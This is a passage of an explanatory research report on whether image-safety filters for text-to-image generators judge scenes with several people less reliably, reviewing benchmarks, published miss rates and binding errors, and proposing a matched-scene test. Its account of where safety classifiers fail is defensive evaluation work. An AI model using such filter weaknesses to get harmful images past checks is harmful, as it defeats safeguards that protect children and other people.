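Their prompt classifier also assigns only one restricted character to each prompt. If a prompt names both Elsa and Snow White, the classifier can flag it as restricted but can't label it with both characters. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and list scenes with several characters as a next step. A second check, partway through image generation, can still block the image.

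The complete system's safety rate ranged from 97.9% to 98.8% across the five generators. This measure counts every blocked request as safe, so a system that blocked every group scene would score perfectly on those scenes. Wang and colleagues measured overblocking separately and found that the system blocked or visibly altered 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests. That rate also combines scenes with one character and scenes with several.

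### Tests that don't record the number of people

T2ISafety's fairness prompts are the only clear case of a test without groups. All 236 use the pattern "a person who is" or "a person who has", followed by a trait, an activity or an illness. But these prompts measure bias in generators, not the accuracy of filters. The other 2,433 test prompts cover toxicity and privacy. Their categories include bullying and public shaming, which usually involve at least two people, so at least one of these prompts very likely describes a group.

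I2P probably contains group scenes because some of the keywords used to collect its prompts describe things people do to each other. Schramowski and colleagues searched Lexica with 26 keywords and phrases, including "bullying" and "mocking", and collected the prompts behind up to 250 pictures for each. The search returned pictures that resembled the keyword, so a result for "bullying" might show two people in a confrontation or one person looking miserable.

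In their datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's contents, Schramowski and colleagues say that the dataset does not identify any groups of people, for example by age or gender. Each prompt's entry includes its categories, a toxicity score and the share of its pictures that each of several classifiers flagged, but no count of people. The entry also includes the settings for recreating the pictures in Stable Diffusion, so other researchers could do that and count the people themselves.

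They would have to count people in the pictures and not in the prompts, because generators don't always draw the requested number.

I2P would be a weak basis for such a count because many of its prompts no longer produce much harmful material. Wang and colleagues ran the pornography prompts from several tests through five recent generators. Their automatic judge flagged between 3.2% and 16.5% of the pictures from I2P's prompts, compared with 30.5% to 76.9% for RevGen's. After setting aside pictures that show only one person, researchers might have few harmful ones left for testing a filter.

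UnsafeBench provides finished pictures, which makes counting easier. Qu and colleagues labeled each picture as real or generated and as safe or unsafe, and recorded the category of each unsafe one. They also divided some pictures into panels, which varies the layout but doesn't test scenes with more people.

Scores broken down by category can't replace scores broken down by number of people. ImageGuard's F1 score was 0.93 for sexual content and 0.47 for humiliation, a category that includes bullying. F1 combines the share of relevant pictures a filter finds with the share of its positive results that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Humiliation may be hard to detect because it often depends on what one person is doing to another, but the category is also vague, and people disagree about what counts.

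### One label for the whole picture

Even a test full of group scenes might not show whether a filter interprets them correctly, because most labels apply to the whole picture. In UnsafeBench, two researchers independently labelled each picture safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third gave an opinion when they disagreed. They then assigned each unsafe picture one category, choosing the main one if it contained several kinds of unsafe content. T2ISafety's annotators followed the same rule.

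Suppose the man in the blue suit is pointing a gun and the woman in the red coat is wearing a hateful symbol. The annotators might label the picture "violence", which leaves no record of the symbol. A filter that detected only the gun would be scored as fully correct, and so would one that attributed the gun to the woman.

Whole-image labels are also uncertain. Agreement among UnsafeBench's annotators was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A filter may therefore disagree with the final label because the image is hard to judge, rather than because the filter made a clear mistake.

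T2I-RiskyPrompt goes further than the other tests because a prompt can belong to several categories and people wrote down which visual elements made its pictures risky. A vision-language model uses this explanation to check whether a new picture contains those elements. A small model was right 91.8% of the time. The explanations could be the basis for per-person labels, but they would have to specify which person has each element. "A man with a gun" would identify the person in a picture of one man and one woman, but not in a picture of four men.

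This method suits a test better than a live filter, since the model is told what to look for. Zhu and colleagues tested a method that a live filter could use. With a general safety policy, GPT-5.4 recognized 62.6% of 500 harmful pictures. It recognized 90.8% when they split the decision into separate questions about the content, the harm and how the picture supports that harm. Neither version flagged any of 200 harmless pictures. The split method probably had some advantage because the researchers designed it around the kinds of harm in their test. The result still suggests that breaking one judgement into parts can help. Checking each person separately would be another way to do this, but FVH-Bench doesn't test it.

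Their results also show that a good score on one test may not carry over to kinds of pictures the test lacks. ImageGuard scored 0.78 for toxicity on its own researchers' test but recognized only 20.4% of the harmful pictures from FVH-Bench. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large to ignore. It doesn't predict a similar drop for group scenes, because diagrams and forged records differ from ordinary scenes much more than a picture of four people differs from a portrait.

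More data alone doesn't solve the problem. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes a training collection of 746,895 images in 15 categories of harm. Reviewers checked 100 images per category, along with the users' requests and the models' responses, and found 94.3% of the 4,500 instances correct. Sampling by category covers every kind of harm, but the sample may still contain too few pictures of several people to reveal a higher error rate for such pictures.

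### What developers report about their filters

OpenAI's published figures don't separate group pictures from portraits. For example, the 97% detection rate for GPT-4o's 2025 age classifier covers photographs of a child alone or among adults. A more informative test would give separate rates for a child alone, a child with adults, one adult and several adults.

The breakdown by policy area in the later system card for Images 2.5 doesn't fill this gap, because an area such as violence can include anything from a portrait of an injured person to a battle.

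Independent researchers have tested some developers' filters on generated pictures. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares the results of three filters with human labels on 400 pictures. OpenAI's Moderation API matched the labels 89.2% of the time, a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion 73.5%, and the safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion 59.0%. Stable Diffusion's checker scored lower partly because it looks mainly for sexual content, while the human annotators judged safety more broadly.

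ShieldGemma 2, an open filter that Google released in 2025, scores each picture for violence, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. *Going PLACES* (2026) describes a test of the filter on pictures that participants in the Global South had marked as harmful. ShieldGemma 2 rated 55.5% of them safe in all three categories. Some of these pictures may show harms that the filter doesn't cover, but that can't fully explain the result, because the filter most often missed pictures that participants had marked as sexually explicit. The participants and Google may define "sexually explicit" differently.

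On FVH-Bench, ShieldGemma 2 recognized 5.6% of harmful pictures. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025, recognized 14.6% from the picture alone and 43.0% when it also received the prompt. The prompt would probably help less if the generator had given an attribute to the wrong person.

T2ISafety also provides a rare published check of age labels. ImageGuard assigns people to one of four age groups, from children to the elderly, and scored 0.83 for age and 0.97 for gender on its own test. Li and colleagues then compared its labels with human ones on pictures from HunyuanDiT, a generator not used for the training data. Agreement was 0.44 for age and 0.84 for gender on the scale used for UnsafeBench's annotators. Age labels are evidently much less reliable than gender labels on unfamiliar pictures. Each test prompt asked for one person, so the result doesn't show how well ImageGuard would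 label the ages of two people together.

### What an overall score can hide

Suppose a filter faces a test of 1,000 pictures, of which 900 show one person and 100 show a group. It is right about 98% of the single-person pictures and 80% of the group pictures. If w is the share of group pictures, a₁ the accuracy on single people and a₂ the accuracy on groups, the overall accuracy is:

A = (1 − w) × a₁ + w × a₂ = 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.962

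The filter's overall score is high, at 96.2%, but it makes 20 mistakes on the 100 group pictures and 18 on the 900 single-person pictures. If its accuracy on group pictures fell to 50%, no better than chance, its overall score would still be 93.2%.

Ranking filters by average accuracy can also put the wrong one first. A second filter that is right 96% of the time on both kinds of picture would rank just below the first overall, even though it would make only four mistakes on groups instead of 20. If half of a service's pictures showed groups, the first filter's accuracy would be 89% and the second's would still be 96%.

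Someone who sees only the overall score can work out how bad the hidden result might be. Accuracy on groups is lowest if the filter makes no mistakes on single people, which gives:

lowest possible a₂ = (A − (1 − w)) / w = (0.962 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.62

An overall score of 96.2% is therefore compatible with any accuracy on groups between 62% and 100%. Calculating even this range requires knowing what share of the pictures show groups, which the tests in the table don't report.

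The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's 2026 figures for Images 2.0, where the two filters together missed 27 of 685 violating images, a catch rate of 96.1%. If 69 of the 685 images showed several people, the catch rate for groups could be anywhere from 61%, if all 27 misses were among them, to 100%, if none were. There is no reason to think either extreme is true, but the published figures don't rule them out.

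In UnsafeBench, the overall scores of GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, hide large differences between real and generated pictures. The model scored almost the same overall on real pictures (0.712) as on generated ones (0.707). But its score for hateful content was 0.556 on real pictures and only 0.254 on generated ones, while its score for political content was 0.605 on real pictures and 0.909 on generated ones. These differences largely cancelled out in the overall scores. UnsafeBench shows them because it records the source of every picture. It would also need to record the number of people in each picture to show whether there is a similar pattern in group scenes.

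A single score can also combine two opposite kinds of mistake. On hateful content, GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of safe pictures and missed 14.4% of unsafe ones. Q16, an older classifier, wrongly flagged 16.6% and missed 30.6%. In the invented test, the 20 mistakes on group pictures could all be harmless family photographs that the filter blocked, or all be harmful pictures that it let through. A developer would make the filter less strict in the first case and stricter in the second.

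A small number of group pictures also makes accuracy estimates imprecise. With 100 group pictures, chance alone could move a measured accuracy of 80% by about eight points in either direction. If a tenth of the 400 pictures in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* showed groups, there would be only 40, and the margin would be about 12 points.

Researchers could start with UnsafeBench, an existing set of pictures that is available on request for research. A person detector could sort the pictures by number of people, with humans checking the crowded scenes. If a tenth of the pictures showed groups, and groups were unsafe as often as the other pictures, there would be about 1,000 group pictures, about 400 of them unsafe. That would be enough to estimate overall accuracy on groups, but each of the 11 categories would have an average of only 37 unsafe pictures.

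The categories matter because violence and harassment probably involve several people more often than self-harm does. A filter that is weak on harassment would therefore appear weak on groups, even if the number of people did not affect its accuracy. A fair comparison would match group and single-person pictures by category and source, and report missed harm and false alarms separately.

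## Whether several people in one image make safety decisions worse

Suppose an image service has a rule against showing minors drinking alcohol. A user asks for a picture of a family dinner where the parents have wine and the children have juice. The request is harmless, but if the generator puts a glass of wine in a child's hand, the picture breaks the rule and the service has to catch it.

Misbinding could cause safety errors in this way only if several conditions all hold, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

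| Step in the argument | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| The generator sometimes depicts something the prompt didn't ask for | Strongly. Many tests have measured it, mostly for faces, clothes and objects |
| A prompt filter can't detect this | Completely. It checks the request, and the request is harmless |
| The image filter then has to tell who has which attribute | Only for rules about a combination of attributes in one person |
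| Image filters do this less reliably when several people share the picture | Fairly well for older classifiers and small open models, but only indirectly for commercial filters |

### When a rule depends on who has what

The tests described so far didn't cover drinks, so any figure for how often a generator would give a child the wine is a guess. In MultiBind, the best generators put the right clothes on about 95% of people, and they may do at least as well with glasses.

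When the generator produces a violating picture from a harmless prompt, the prompt filter has nothing to detect, so only the image filter can catch the violation. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the two filters together missed 3.9% of violating pictures, while the image filter alone missed 12.7%, so 12.7% is the better guide to the miss rate in these cases.

Many safety rules don't depend on which person has which attribute. A rule against gore, for example, applies no matter who is bleeding. A service can also write its rules to avoid the problem, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it treated every uploaded photograph containing a child the same way.

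A rule about minors drinking is different, because detecting the ingredients isn't enough. Take a filter that registers only "child" and "wine" and blocks every picture containing both. It can't tell a family dinner from a violation. Suppose that each person at a dinner has a 30% chance of being a child, that half the adults have wine, and that no child does. Every picture is then harmless, and the chance that the filter blocks a picture of n people is:

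P(n) = 1 − 0.7ⁿ − 0.65ⁿ + 0.35ⁿ

Here 0.7ⁿ is the chance that nobody is a child and 0.65ⁿ is the chance that nobody has wine. The last term adds back the pictures with neither, which the formula would otherwise subtract twice. The result is zero for one person, 21% for two, 43% for three and 72% for five.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. This filter makes no mistakes on portraits, because if the only person in a picture is a child and there is a glass of wine, the picture shows a child with wine. A developer who tested the filter only on portraits would therefore give it a perfect score.

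### What one summary vector leaves out

Many real filters are more sophisticated than this, but some may have a similar weakness. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that also has an image encoder, which summarizes a picture in a single vector. A filter can compare that vector with the vectors for forbidden subjects or pass it to a small classifier. *InGuard* names two CLIP-based filters: the safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion and the LAION classifier, which screens large collections of training images. Li and colleagues, who built T2ISafety, warn that CLIP-based filters often misjudge context and miss unsafe pictures.

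*VisoGender* (2023) tests fairly directly how a second person in a photograph affects a model's choice of pronoun. Its 690 photographs cover 23 occupations, each with 10 photographs of one person and 20 of two people. CLIP chooses between captions such as "the doctor and her patient" and "the doctor and his patient". In half of the two-person photographs, both people have the same gender, so a model can pick the right pronoun without knowing which of them is the doctor. The table gives the share of correct pronouns. Guessing would score 50%.

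| Model | One person | Two people, same gender | Two people, different genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92% | 79% | 36% |
| OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion pictures | 96% | 77% | 44% |
| BLIP-2, which writes captions | 92% | 93% | 60% |
| GIT, which writes captions | 96% | 97% | 48% |

Adding a second person of the same gender did not affect BLIP-2's or GIT's accuracy. Their accuracy fell sharply only when the two people differed in gender, so the difficulty was matching a gender to the right person rather than the extra person alone. CLIP lost accuracy in both cases. It may have scored below 50% on mixed-gender pairs because it linked the pronoun to the nearest noun, "patient", rather than to the doctor.

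The test has two limitations here. A model can fail because it mistakes the patient for the doctor, even if it correctly identifies the woman. The photographs also contain no children, so they can't show whether the same errors occur with age.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, looked for the cause inside the image encoder. They asked how much a vector reveals about which features belong together, once it is known which features are in the picture. Their measure is:

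β = 1 − H(O | Z, F) / H(O | F)

F is the list of features present, O is the list of combinations present, Z is the vector and H is uncertainty in bits. For example, a picture might contain one adult, one child, one glass of wine and one glass of juice. If each person has one glass, there are two possible arrangements, and the uncertainty is one bit if they are equally likely. A vector scores 100% if it identifies who has the wine and zero if it contains no information about this.

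The researchers tested DINOv2, an image encoder that learned from pictures without captions, on pictures of 18 coloured shapes. Its single summary vector scored 42.4%, while the full set of vectors, one for each small region of the picture, scored 94.1%. These scores aren't accuracy rates. In the two-person example, a vector that allowed a correct guess 86% of the time would score about 42%, and one that allowed it 99% of the time would score about 92%. The summary vector still loses much of the information about which colour belongs to which shape, but it keeps about four fifths of the information about which colours and shapes are present.

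In a related test with a slightly different summary, CLIP scored 47.7%, and a version that takes larger images scored 56.4%. Binding is also harder when objects hide each other. DINOv2 scored 58.7% on three-dimensional scenes viewed from high up and 45.0% on scenes viewed from a low angle, where more objects overlapped, much as people around a table do.

Two facts limit what we can conclude from these results. A scene with eighteen shapes is much more crowded than a photo of a family dinner. Huang and colleagues also trained separate decoders to extract the information, and a filter may not use everything that a decoder can find. The summary vector's low score is therefore stronger evidence than the regional vectors' high score, because a filter can't use information that the vector doesn't contain.

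A test with clothes supports this. In *Evaluating Attribute Confusion in Fashion Text-to-Image Generation*, Liu, Girella and colleagues (2025) swapped the attributes in descriptions of outfits, so that "a dotted dress and a striped shirt" became "a striped dress and a dotted shirt". They checked which description each automatic metric rated higher for the same picture. CLIPScore, which compares CLIP's vectors for the picture and the text, rated the wrong one higher 46.1% of the time, little better than guessing. VQAScore, which asks a vision-language model whether the picture matches the description, did so only 4.62% of the time.

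### Vision-language models and the second person

Vision-language models usually receive the vectors for all regions of a picture, so they have more information than a CLIP-based filter. They also recognize the gender of a single person well. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), the answers of every model in the study to "What is the gender of this person?" matched human labels more than 94% of the time across 204,671 pictures.

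Pictures of two people are still harder for recent models than pictures of one. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six open models on 138 photographs of one person and 256 of two from the VisoGender collection. The models had to continue a phrase such as "The doctor and" with "his" or "her".

| Model | Wrong pronoun, one person | Wrong pronoun, two people |
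|---|---|---|
| Idefics3 | 0.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 1.4% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 5.1% | 17.6% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 6.5% | 23.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 13.8% | 23.8% |

The results combine same-gender and mixed-gender pairs. If half the photographs show mixed pairs, as in the full collection, and nearly all the errors involve mixed pairs, as they did for the older captioning models, Qwen3-VL gets about a third of mixed pairs wrong. A strong score on single people is evidently a poor predictor of accuracy on pairs. Qwen-VL and the much newer Qwen3-VL did equally well on one person and about equally badly on two.

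Xiang and colleagues also put worked examples in the prompt, as developers sometimes do when writing instructions for a filter. With eight examples that all featured men, Qwen3-VL got the pronoun wrong for 3.8% of women pictured alone but for 64.6% of women pictured with another person. Irrelevant context seems to influence the model's answer far more when the model cannot reliably tell who is who. Examples that do no harm on portraits could therefore distort a filter's decisions about groups.

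Most of these models have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards, and predicting the next word is a different task from answering a question about a safety rule. A large commercial model may well do better. But the failure isn't unique to BLIP, an old model whose agreement with people fell almost to chance when it annotated pairs in the Paired Stereotype Test.

### Why people who share features are harder to separate

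*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested four commercial models: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models made no mistakes when looking for a green circle among red ones, even with 50 distracting shapes. But when they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90% with five shapes and fell considerably as the number grew.

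The other objects therefore caused errors only when they shared features with the target, no matter how many there were. A family dinner resembles the harder task, because a filter has to look for a child with wine among adults with wine and children with juice. Finding the only child in a room of adults should be much easier.

The same researchers asked the models to describe crowded scenes and counted the sets of three objects in each scene that could lead to a false combination. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could lead a model to report a yellow X that isn't there. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most such sets. They also made more errors as the number of objects rose, so shared features weren't the whole explanation in this task. At the dinner, an adult with wine, an adult with juice and a child with juice could be mixed up to produce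 a child with wine. One person of each kind makes one such trio, and two of each kind make eight.

More recent work on open models suggests how the confusion arises. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found that when Qwen2.5-VL looked for a target, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape. Some explanations of misbinding in generators also involve attention to the wrong person. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models use an internal index based on an object's position to keep its features together, and traced binding errors to failures of that index. If filters work the same way, people who hug or stand in front of each other should be the hardest to tell apart, because their positions are nearly the same. Huang and colleagues' results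 on overlapping objects fit this prediction, but their tests used shapes rather than people.

### Checking one person at a time

If the problem is handling several people at once, a filter could deal with them separately. Campbell and colleagues tried this with pairs of shapes. When they divided a picture into separate images, GPT-4v's accuracy at reporting all the shapes' features rose from 85% to 100%, and GPT-4o's from 97% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini Ultra 1.5 already scored 100% on the undivided picture, so simple scenes don't confuse every model.

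Haputhanthri and colleagues got a similar benefit without cutting up the picture. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL to answer directly and another to list each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. Both versions found a single target almost perfectly. When the researchers changed the number of targets and used new combinations of colour and shape, only the version that listed the objects stayed accurate. A filter could also list each person's position, apparent age and drink before applying the rule. The benefit was smaller in ordinary photographs, where both versions had trouble counting people and objects even within the range they had trained on.

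Localized VQAScore, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, is closer to a practical check. It was designed to evaluate generated fashion pictures, and it works in three stages:

1. A segmentation model outlines one garment, and software blurs everything outside the outline and crops the picture around it.
2. A vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about that garment. For a prompt with a pink blazer and gold trousers, it answers whether the blazer is pink and also whether it is gold.
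3. The software combines the answers into a score. A missing pink counts against recall, and gold on the blazer counts against precision.

The question about gold distinguishes this method from most others. A score that checks only for the requested attributes can miss leakage, because a blazer with pink and gold patches would pass.

On the swapped descriptions, Localized VQAScore never scored the wrong one higher, while ordinary VQAScore did so in 4.62% of cases. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 65, and if there were 65 cases, the difference is three errors against none, which could easily be chance. The comparison with human judgements is more informative. Liu and colleagues sorted pictures into 25 groups and ranked the groups. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.82 for the localized score and 0.70 for ordinary VQAScore, where 1 would be perfect.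 But a filter has to judge each picture correctly, and as in MIBE's comparison of automatic scores, that is harder than ranking groups of pictures.

The result also depended heavily on the outlines. With a less accurate segmentation model, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.68, below that of the ordinary score. Two people with their arms around each other are harder to separate than a shirt and a pair of trousers, and a tight crop around a child could leave out the hand that is actually holding the glass.

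People also agree more when they consider one item at a time. In Liu and colleagues' study, an average of 63.5% of annotators chose the most common answer when they rated a whole picture from 1 to 5, and 93.2% did so when they answered a yes-or-no question about one garment. Part of this increase comes from having only two answers to choose from, but the result is still a good reason to ask safety-test labelers about each person in an image separately.

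### How well software estimates age in a group

A per-person check for underage drinking also needs an estimate of each person's age. *MiVOLO* (Kuprashevich and Tolstykh, 2023) describes a system that detects everyone in a photograph, matches faces to bodies, and estimates each person's age and gender from both. The system can use the body alone when the face is hidden, which should help in crowded scenes.

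Good evidence on how age estimators' accuracy changes in group images is hard to find. Several standard test collections, including FairFace, Adience and AgeDB, consist mainly of pictures centred on one face, so an estimator's score on them doesn't show how accurate it is when a face is small or half covered by someone else. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh's collection would be better because it has separate labels for 84,192 people in 67,159 everyday photographs. Researchers could use it to compare errors by face size, how much of the person is hidden and the number of people nearby.

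Even perfect separation wouldn't make age easy to judge. To label the collection, Kuprashevich and Tolstykh combined ten people's guesses about each person. On control pictures with known ages, the plain average of the guesses had a mean error of 4.8 years. Giving more weight to the more accurate annotators reduced the error to 3.5 years. Software may do better, and Kuprashevich and Tolstykh report that theirs beat human guesses in most age ranges, but an error of a few years matters a great deal when a rule depends on whether someone is 17 or 20.

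### How false alarms add up

Per-person checks have a cost that grows with the size of the group. If a check wrongly flags each harmless person with probability f, independently of the others, the chance that it flags somebody in a picture of n people is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| People in the picture | Chance of a false alarm when f is 2% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
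| 20 | 33.2% |

A group picture is more likely than a portrait to be wrongly blocked, even when binding works correctly. The check is just as accurate for each person, but it has more chances to make a mistake, and a single mistake blocks the picture.

The check's errors may not be independent, so the true figure for five people could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. It would be 2% if the check always failed on everyone at once, perhaps because of poor lighting, and 10% if it never failed on two people in the same picture. The error rate also varies from person to person. An age check will rarely flag a group of grandparents, but if it mistakes one in ten students in their early twenties for a minor, and these errors are independent, it will flag 41% of pictures of five such students drinking wine.

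To keep false alarms at 2% for pictures of five people, a developer would have to cut the rate per person to 0.4%. The usual way to do this is to require stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but the check will then miss more real violations.

Binding errors would add to this, and they could grow faster. The filter can mistakenly attribute wine from any adult who is drinking to any child who isn't, so the number of possible mistakes is the number of these adults times the number of these children. If each pairing independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of a false alarm is 3.9% for a dinner with two of each and 14.9% for one with four of each.

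No similar formula predicts missed violations. Suppose one child in a picture has wine, and a per-person check misses that child with probability m. Adding four harmless people doesn't by itself raise m. It may slightly lower the chance of releasing the picture, because the check might wrongly flag one of them, with probability f for each person, and block the picture. If m is 10% and f is 2%, the chance of release falls from 10% to about 9.2%.

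That calculation assumes that m stays the same, but m may rise in a group because the child's face is smaller, an adult partly hides the glass, or the filter assigns the wine to the adult. If m rises to 20%, the chance of releasing the picture is about 18%. Only measurement can show whether m rises and by how much, so the case that groups cause more false alarms is much stronger than the case that they cause more missed violations.

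### Reasons the effect may be small

An image filter examines the finished picture, so it treats a child with a glass of wine the same way whether the user asked for that or the generator made a mistake. In one example from *InGuard*, the system tried to alter a request for a restricted character so that the picture would be acceptable. The alteration failed, but a detector that later examined the half-finished picture stopped it.

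A crude filter can raise false alarms without missing violations. The filter that blocks every picture with a child and wine is a nuisance to families, but it catches a child with wine as long as it detects both, even if it assigns the wine to the wrong person. Poor binding may be acceptable for a service where missed violations matter much more than false alarms, and this may be why some rules for pictures of children are so broad.

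Misbinding can also make a picture harmless. If a user asks for a child with wine and an adult with juice, and the request gets past the prompt filter, a generator that swaps the drinks produces a picture of an ordinary family dinner. Whether misbinding adds or removes violations overall depends on the mix of requests. If 10,000 harmless dinner requests and 100 violating ones reached a generator that swaps the drinks 1% of the time, it would create about 100 violations that nobody asked for and prevent about one.

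Safety tests often have the opposite mix. If a test consists entirely of prompts designed to produce violations, misbinding can prevent many violations but cause almost none. Such a test could make group scenes look safer than they are in ordinary use. Developers would also need to run many harmless group prompts and count the violations in the results.

### A test with matched scenes

To find out whether additional people make a filter less reliable, researchers would need scenes that differ in nothing else. They could assemble them from separate photographs, with coloured water in the glasses:

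1. Start with one person at a table, either an adult or a child, with either wine or juice. Only the child with wine breaks the rule.
2. Add one, three or seven other people without changing the first person's size, position or lighting.
3. Make two versions of each group. In one, the others are adults without drinks. In the other, they include adults with wine.
4. For groups that contain both an adult with wine and a child with juice, make a second picture in which those two exchange glasses.

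The exchanged pairs test binding most directly. Both pictures in a pair contain the same people and the same drinks, but only one breaks the rule. A filter that detects only which people and drinks are present will give both pictures the same answer, so it will be right about exactly one of them.

Comparing the two versions of each group helps explain any errors. If adding adults with wine makes the filter miss the child with wine more often, but adding adults without drinks does not, shared features are the likely cause, as in Campbell and colleagues' search task. If both increase misses equally, the cause is more likely clutter. If the added people make no difference, the worry about missed violations is unfounded for that filter, at least when faces stay the same size. A further set of images in which faces shrink as the group grows, as they do in real photographs, would show the effect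 in practice.

Researchers should report missed violations and false alarms separately for each group size. If the filter gives a reason for its decision, they should also check which person it flagged, and blocking the right picture because of the wrong person should not count as a pass. For filters that follow written rules, a public version of the test could use a harmless rule instead of the real policy, such as one that nobody in a red coat may hold an umbrella. Filters with fixed categories would need pictures that fall under their actual policies.

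Matching also reduces the number of pictures needed. Suppose a filter misses 10% of violations when the person is alone and 15% when the person is in a group. With unrelated pictures, researchers would need about 690 of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With matched scenes, they can count how often the filter's answer changes when other people are added. If it changes from right to wrong in 7% of scenes and from wrong to right in 2%, about 280 scenes are enough.

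This would measure the filter, but what reaches the user depends on the generator as well. If g is the share of harmless group prompts for which the generator creates a violation, and m is the share of those violations that the image filter misses, the share of harmless prompts that end in a released violation is:

R = g × m

If g is 1% and m is 10%, one dinner picture in 1,000 contains a violation that the filter misses. But m must be measured on the generator's mistakes, not on a general collection of unsafe pictures, because people who look alike or overlap may be difficult for both the generator and the filter. If the generator's mistakes occur mostly in scenes where the filter misses 30% of violations, the rate rises to three in 1,000, even if the filter misses an average of only 10% on other pictures.
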